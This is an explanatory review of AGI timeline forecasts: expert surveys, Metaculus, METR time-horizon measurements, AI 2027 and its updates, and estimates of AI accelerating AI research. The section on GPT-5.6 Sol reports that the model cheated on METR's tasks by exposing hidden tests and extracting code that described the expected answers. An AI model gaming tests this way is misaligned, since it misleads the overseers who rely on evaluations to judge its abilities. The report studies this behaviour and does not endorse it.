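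LEAP's short-range forecasts of AI have again been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years sooner than expected. The jump is less dramatic than it looks because, according to a note under the post, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the top four earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them.

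In the eighth wave, panelists expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other risks, so the spring 2026 figures remain LEAP's main forecast for the date of AGI.

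### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a track record. It has two well-known questions about AGI, and both require a single system to pass a list of tests.

To count as *weakly general AI*, a system must pass a typed Turing test, score 90% on questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match a student at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. To count as *general AI*, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, average 90% on MMLU, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from the instructions.

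| Forecast as of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | July 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The 2022 medians come from Hadshar, and those for February 2026 come from the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). The July figures come from Metaculus's own list of questions, which showed about 1,800 forecasters on the first question and 1,900 on the second.

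The Metaculus median for general AI had fallen to about 2031 by early 2025 and has since moved later by a year or two. A median can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. Suppose someone always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Her median is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes. The wait on Metaculus was about six years in both early 2025 and July 2026. Even if the progress in between impressed these forecasters, it didn't make them expect AI to pass the full list of tests much sooner.

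The tests may explain part of this. The model car test makes the date for general AI depend on progress in robotics, which has been slower than progress in language. The SAT test requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT papers, and data taken from much of the internet probably contains more. The date for weakly general AI therefore depends partly on when somebody builds an eligible system and tests it. A system could also pass every test on either list and still be unable to do most jobs.

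Some of the tournament's forecasters thought that Metaculus forecasts about AI leaned towards early dates. Participants on the site choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to answer questions about it. In September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal forecasting contest for the first time, so machines may soon produce better short-range forecasts than people. Forecasts about dates decades away cannot yet be scored, whether people or machines make them.

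### From missed benchmarks to long-range dates

If forecasters keep underestimating AI over one or two years, their dates for AGI may also be too late, since a long forecast spans many such periods. Suppose the LEAP experts are right about how far AI has to go but progress is twice as fast as they think. The 24-year wait from 2026 to 2050 would then shrink to 12 years, and AGI would arrive in 2038.

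Forecasters in several groups have also erred in the same direction, expecting slower progress than occurred. Cotra, whose model had already been too slow, published new forecasts in January 2026. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her figures for software engineering much too conservative. Todd found that his projections from March 2025 were too slow, and suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever AI company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years.

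But the calculation that gives 2038 assumes that progress on a benchmark is progress towards AGI. As with the researchers' forecasts for mathematics, an earlier success than expected may only mean that the task needed less general ability than people thought. LEAP's definition covers every desk job, so its date depends on the last one AI masters, while benchmarks mostly cover things AI is already learning to do. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about mathematics and programming but right about how long it will take before AI can run a school.

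The LEAP panelists also knew about the earlier surprises when they answered in 2026, and may have allowed for them. The superforecasters seem to have done so, since their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI experts' in 2022, but their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts' in 2026. It would therefore be a mistake to correct the 2026 dates again for an error made in 2022.

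The programming forecast suggests, however, that experts haven't allowed for enough progress. The institute had published the tournament's results by September 2025, and a few months later the median expert forecast was again too low. The long-range dates are therefore more likely to be too late than too early, but test scores can't show whether they are off by a few years or by fifteen.

The tournament's next set of questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the AI experts at 9%. If an observer now trusts the two groups equally and he does affirm it, their trust in the superforecasters should fall from 50% to 10%. If he doesn't, it should rise only to 52%, because both groups already expected that he wouldn't.

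## METR's time horizons: dates from the length of tasks AI completes

Since March 2025, METR has reported AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. The longest horizon has grown from seconds to hours since 2019, and extending that growth gives a date when AI would complete tasks that take a person a month.

### How METR measures a horizon

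Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks from three sets:

- 66 single steps in a programmer's work, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick out the script from a list of four file names.
- 97 software tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take between a minute and 30 hours. A nine-minute one is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
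- 7 problems in machine learning research, from a collection called RE-Bench, which all count as eight hours.

METR timed skilled professionals doing the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

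Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and a program scores the result. Longer tasks are usually harder for AI, so the researchers fit a falling curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. When a task is as long as the model's 50% horizon, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80% success, usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

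If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, its curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a 2.4-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 60-hour task. These lengths are how long the tasks take a human. The model might finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes or take many hours.

### The results so far

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
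|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction could reduce Opus 4.5's time horizon to a little over four hours.

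That is small next to the uncertainty in the measurements. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about 3 to 12 hours. Much of this error is common to all the models, because if the tasks in the set happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The original paper found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. With a larger set of tasks, METR got a doubling time of 196 days for the same period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89. Later estimates fall between those two rates. The UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic reported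 roughly four months for horizons in general, which is about eightfold growth a year.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from METR changing the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

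Fithian (2026) gives another reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes humans doubles. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

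The fast trend since 2024 includes this easy stretch, because GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. But the stretch can't explain all of the speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and horizons grew twelvefold between that model and Opus 4.6, in a little under a year. That is a doubling about every 97 days, though a rate based on two models is rough.

In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. According to Planned Obsolescence, she had already raised her guess to allow for a faster trend. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would match her forecast.

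The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the faster rate but expects it to end in 2026 or 2027. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. While this used only a small share of their computing power, developers could increase it quickly by moving computing power from other uses. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. This is a good reason not to project the 89-day doubling time many years ahead, though the next few doublings could still be fast.

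### When AI would complete a month's work

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, reaching 167 takes 3.8 doublings. For 80% success, the starting point is the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.75 doublings.

| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
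|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | April 2029 |

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach the 50% milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031. All three dates in the middle column are earlier, mainly because models released since then have outperformed the old trend.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objects that 50% success is a low standard. An employer would not keep an accountant who got half of their tax returns wrong. A stricter standard makes the dates later, but it did not slow the trend in METR's original paper, where the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon. People also often fail at the longer tasks, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts. But they were working on unfamiliar problems under test conditions and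 would presumably do better in their own jobs.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for much paid work. If the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, a model's 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is about three and a half minutes. AI would then complete month-long tasks at 99% nearly eight doublings after it completes them at 50%. That would be around the end of 2029 if horizons double every four months, or the spring of 2032 if they double every 196 days.

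On these assumptions, accepting Marcus's objection makes the predicted dates two and a half to four years later. But nobody has tested the assumptions, because METR has too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. If models keep making some kinds of mistakes at a constant rate even as they become more capable, reaching 99% reliability could take far longer.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the test

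METR's tasks have become too short for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of those. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated because the best models already complete most of it. A model's estimated horizon therefore depends on a handful of long tasks, and the lengths of some of these are guesses. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

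METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, roughly level with Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. A third way of handling the attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software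 tests* reports that METR considers none of these values reliable.

So the same test results can mean that AI made no progress between February and June, or that it passed the one-month mark seven months before the earliest date in the table. For predicting when AI can do a job, METR's usual rule seems the best of the three, since a programmer who copies the answer from a hidden file hasn't done the work. But the rule probably underestimates what the model could do without cheating, so the 11.3 hours partly reflects the model's behaviour rather than its ability.

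### Test tasks and real jobs

METR times people who know the field but are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this unfamiliarity on small repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A 12-hour horizon may therefore correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

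The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures from inside AI companies, where researchers give AI agents real work. He estimates that the agents complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80% of the time, after a generous adjustment for faulty tools and impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

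A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work double every four months, they will reach today's test results in 20 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly and that the gap is therefore widening.

The data he uses are mixed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the recent rate on METR's tasks.

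The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, because it uses only two points for each month and extends the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But it suggests that Naam could be right about reliability while METR is right about the length of task that AI can sometimes complete. If so, AI at OpenAI is improving at hard tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at easy ones, and the 80% dates in the table are too early for real work.

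Agents' success at OpenAI also depends on the type of task. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A forecaster who used a single horizon for "research" would underestimate agents at monitoring runs and overestimate them at writing this code.

METR has checked whether AI progress is slower on messy work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports extrapolating the trend, though a program could score even the messiest of these tasks, which isn't true of most office work.

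### What long tasks cost

A time horizon doesn't include what the AI costs to run. Toby Ord has asked whether the costs of AI agents are also rising exponentially. Models complete longer tasks partly by using more *inference*, the computation they do while working. If developers get longer horizons by paying for ever more inference, AI could reach a one-month horizon at a price nobody would pay. This would matter particularly for HLMI, which requires machines to do each task more cheaply than people.

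A person's pay for a task doubles when the task is twice as long, so AI keeps its cost advantage unless its own cost more than doubles. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned. Suppose AI costs a tenth as much as a person on 12-hour tasks. If its cost per hour of human work replaced rises by half with each doubling of the horizon, AI will cost about 47% as much as a person by the time it can do month-long tasks. If that hourly cost doubles each time, AI will cost about 40% more than a person.

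These examples leave out falling prices. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance typically falls many-fold within a year, so a task that is too expensive when a model first completes it may soon become cheap. If so, high inference costs would delay the use of AI for month-long tasks by perhaps a year or two.

Spending on agents is no longer trivial, however. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and almost $6 million a year, both far more than a tenth of an ordinary programmer's salary. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and heavy users may run many agents at once, so we can't tell from these sums whether any one task costs more than a person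 would.

### Work that a program can't score

Human-level AI would have to do far more than write software. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to other activities, including driving and operating a computer, though with less reliable data. Horizons can be many times longer in one field than in another, so AI could have a one-month horizon in programming and a horizon of minutes in another field.

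AI has an advantage in fields where a program can check the answer, because developers can train it with reinforcement learning on a huge number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

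METR's newest results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on tests related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an *MIT Technology Review* report, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. They did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

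The most serious obstacle to turning METR's trend into a date for human-level AI is that AI still has a zero success rate at some work, such as designing useful tests, so there is no doubling time to extrapolate. For programming, where AI completes 12-hour tasks, a forecaster who knows how fast that length doubles can calculate when it will reach a month.

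## AI 2027 and its updates: dates that count on AI speeding up AI research

METR's trend gives a date only if the length of tasks that AI completes keeps doubling at a steady rate. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, assumes that progress will speed up because AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year.

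The forecast behind the story has two parts. The first predicts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, which AI 2027 defines as AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extends METR's trend until it reaches that level. The other predicts when AI will get top scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems, and adds the time needed to get from those scores to doing the real job. The second part estimates how much a superhuman coder would speed up research, how soon that would produce a superhuman researcher, how much faster research would then go, and so on up to superintelligence.

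Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The year in the title was not the group's agreed best guess. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* lists the medians for a superhuman coder from people who worked on the forecast, which were 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for three forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

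### A constant speed-up and a compounding one

Forecasters use the word *uplift* for the speed-up that people get from AI. An uplift of 2 means people with AI do in one month what would have taken them two months without it.

When AI speeds up programming, it speeds up research by less, because programming is only part of a researcher's job. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the whole job goes 1.25 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the job would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

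A constant uplift of 2 halves every wait, so ten years of progress takes five. Now suppose that uplift is 2 today but the part above 1 doubles every year, so that uplift is 3 after one year, 5 after two and 9 after three. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace each case delivers:

| Years from now | Uplift stays at 2 | Uplift compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3 |
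| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 26 |

After one year, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart with current benchmarks, but after four years one has produced more than three times as much progress as the other. Measuring a twofold speed-up today therefore does little to show which case is happening.

### Doublings that get shorter

The 2025 model also gave substantial weight to the possibility that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially even before AI sped up research much. In that case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. One reason was that somebody who can finish a one-year project has most of the skills for a two-year project, so later doublings should be easier. Another was that AI that could do every task people can do would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

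This assumption has a large effect on the date. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes 10% less, all the doublings together, however many there are, take less than five years:

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 30 | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| Any number | No limit | Under 5 years |

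Neither the required horizon nor the present one matters much any more. If the present horizon were a thousand times shorter, AI would need ten more doublings to reach the required one, but if it already needed twenty, it would get there only about five months later.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the forecasters had given little justification for the curve and that it fitted past time horizons badly. The forecasters conceded, among other things, that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not closely represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They also dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, the one based on the gap between companies' internal and public models. Lifland's revised forecast gave a superhuman coder by 2027 a lower but still substantial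 probability.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This is partly fair, since data from before a trend bends can't show that it will bend. But that also makes the curve a guess, along with the five-year limit that follows from it.

The old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 in case the model had mistakes of this kind that he hadn't found. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had done so, and that 2030 now looked more accurate.

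### The later model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one forecasts the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates earlier:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
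|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In August the AI Futures Project added a method that doesn't need time horizons, partly because forecasters disagree so much about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The method assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, and extends that trend until it reaches the uplift an automated coder would provide.

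Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the full model's figure, adds less than four months. Today's uplift is a bigger problem, because the evidence for it varies so widely:

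| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its study understated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overstate it.

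A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that an AI that multiplies programmers' output by 20 still produces nothing if the company fires the programmers. The importance of AI therefore depends on whether it can work alone. The full model is meant to account for this by estimating the share of coding tasks that AI can do without help, but a survey about speed is only indirect evidence of that share.

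The project also extrapolated time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, and got similar dates from all three methods. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The project admits that its members might unconsciously have favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift estimates.

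### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 included many predictions that people could check within a year or two. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update gives roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how the group averages them.

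In the AI 2027 scenario, coding is automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months and happen in the summer of 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and happen in early 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, but they expected even slower progress unless AI made up for slowing growth in computing power and staff.

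The authors graded their own work, and the result depended partly on their method. In February, averaging individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging categories of prediction gave 65%, though they thought the first average was a worse measure. They judged that their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. They had been wrong that China would merge its AI projects, and wrong about how much the public would care about AI.

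AI 2027 was on schedule in 2026, but that only modestly supports its later dates. Most of what it predicted for 2025 and 2026 required existing trends to continue, while its events of 2027 require AI's speedup of AI research to compound.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Much of the evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research comes from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a large rise in the amount of code its engineers produce, but more code isn't necessarily better code. In September 2026, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

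OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This is hard to reconcile with its later data, in which agents succeeded at only 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. A chart that Willison reproduced from the company's report shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. The chart shows how much OpenAI relies on agents but doesn't measure how much they speed up its research.

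Also in September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper whose tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The first detailed outside check came in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. These are the main figures and who produced them:

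| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic, rated by its own models |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8× | Anthropic |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | 12× | Anthropic staff, in informal polls and interviews |
| Pace of progress on Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9× | METR, from Anthropic's data |
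| The same, including other companies' models | 1.4× | METR |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the estimate of 1.9. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

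If Anthropic's research really went 12 times as fast, its models should be improving much more than twice as fast. The gap between 12 and 1.9 probably exists partly because staff overestimate how much AI helps them, and partly because they do their own work faster while something else, such as waiting for experiments to run, holds the company back.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as following an unchanged trend, except for one jump with the Mythos model. (RSI is *recursive self-improvement*, AI that improves AI.) He writes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on that model, which is compatible with METR's estimate.

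METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, and said that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

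*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by the OpenAI employee Dean Ball, reports that some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were sceptical, partly because Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training answers only part of this objection, because companies also use chips for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for work other than final training runs. More experiments could explain some of the progress that METR attributes to AI.

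Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

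They start from METR's two estimates. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a multiplicative scale, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In the scenario, AI reaches that speedup five months later than it did in reality.

Three months earlier, in August, the same group had judged that reality was behind the scenario. That grading averaged many measures, while the November one used a single measure that the group considers especially important. Still, the new date depends heavily on an estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3. If it were 1.3, the same calculation would give an AI speed-up of only about 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year.

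In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi also moved towards earlier dates, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A speed-up can come from a feedback loop without the loop running away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what running away would require. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. It happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

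- The return to research is the percentage rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms from 1% more research effort, once the growth of both has settled down. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues use 1.
- The second number is the proportional rise in research productivity when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.
- The third is the number of points that AI gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. This is about 6.5.

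For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out, so the product is about 0.6. They add that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

With a loop of 0.6, each 1% of progress still leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If staff and computing power keep growing as before, progress in this simple version of the model eventually becomes 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. A loop of 0.5 makes it twice as fast. A loop well below the threshold could therefore produce METR's twofold pace, so that pace alone isn't evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a loop can cross the threshold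 before anybody sees progress accelerate.

The 0.6 is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and choosing a different one, with everything else unchanged, can reverse the conclusion:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain in research productivity needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3× | 15% | 0.6 |
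| 3.5× | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10× | 7% | 1.2 |

The 9% is also uncertain because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is enough to sustain itself, so it would have to be five to ten times stronger. He also argues that on OpenAI's research tasks, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implied. If agents remain unreliable even on short tasks, researchers have to keep checking their work, and smarter models save them less time.

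METR's study is some evidence against Naam. By the same simple calculation, a loop of 0.2 speeds up progress only 1.25-fold, less than the 1.7-fold speedup that METR's central estimates imply. But Naam could still be right if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

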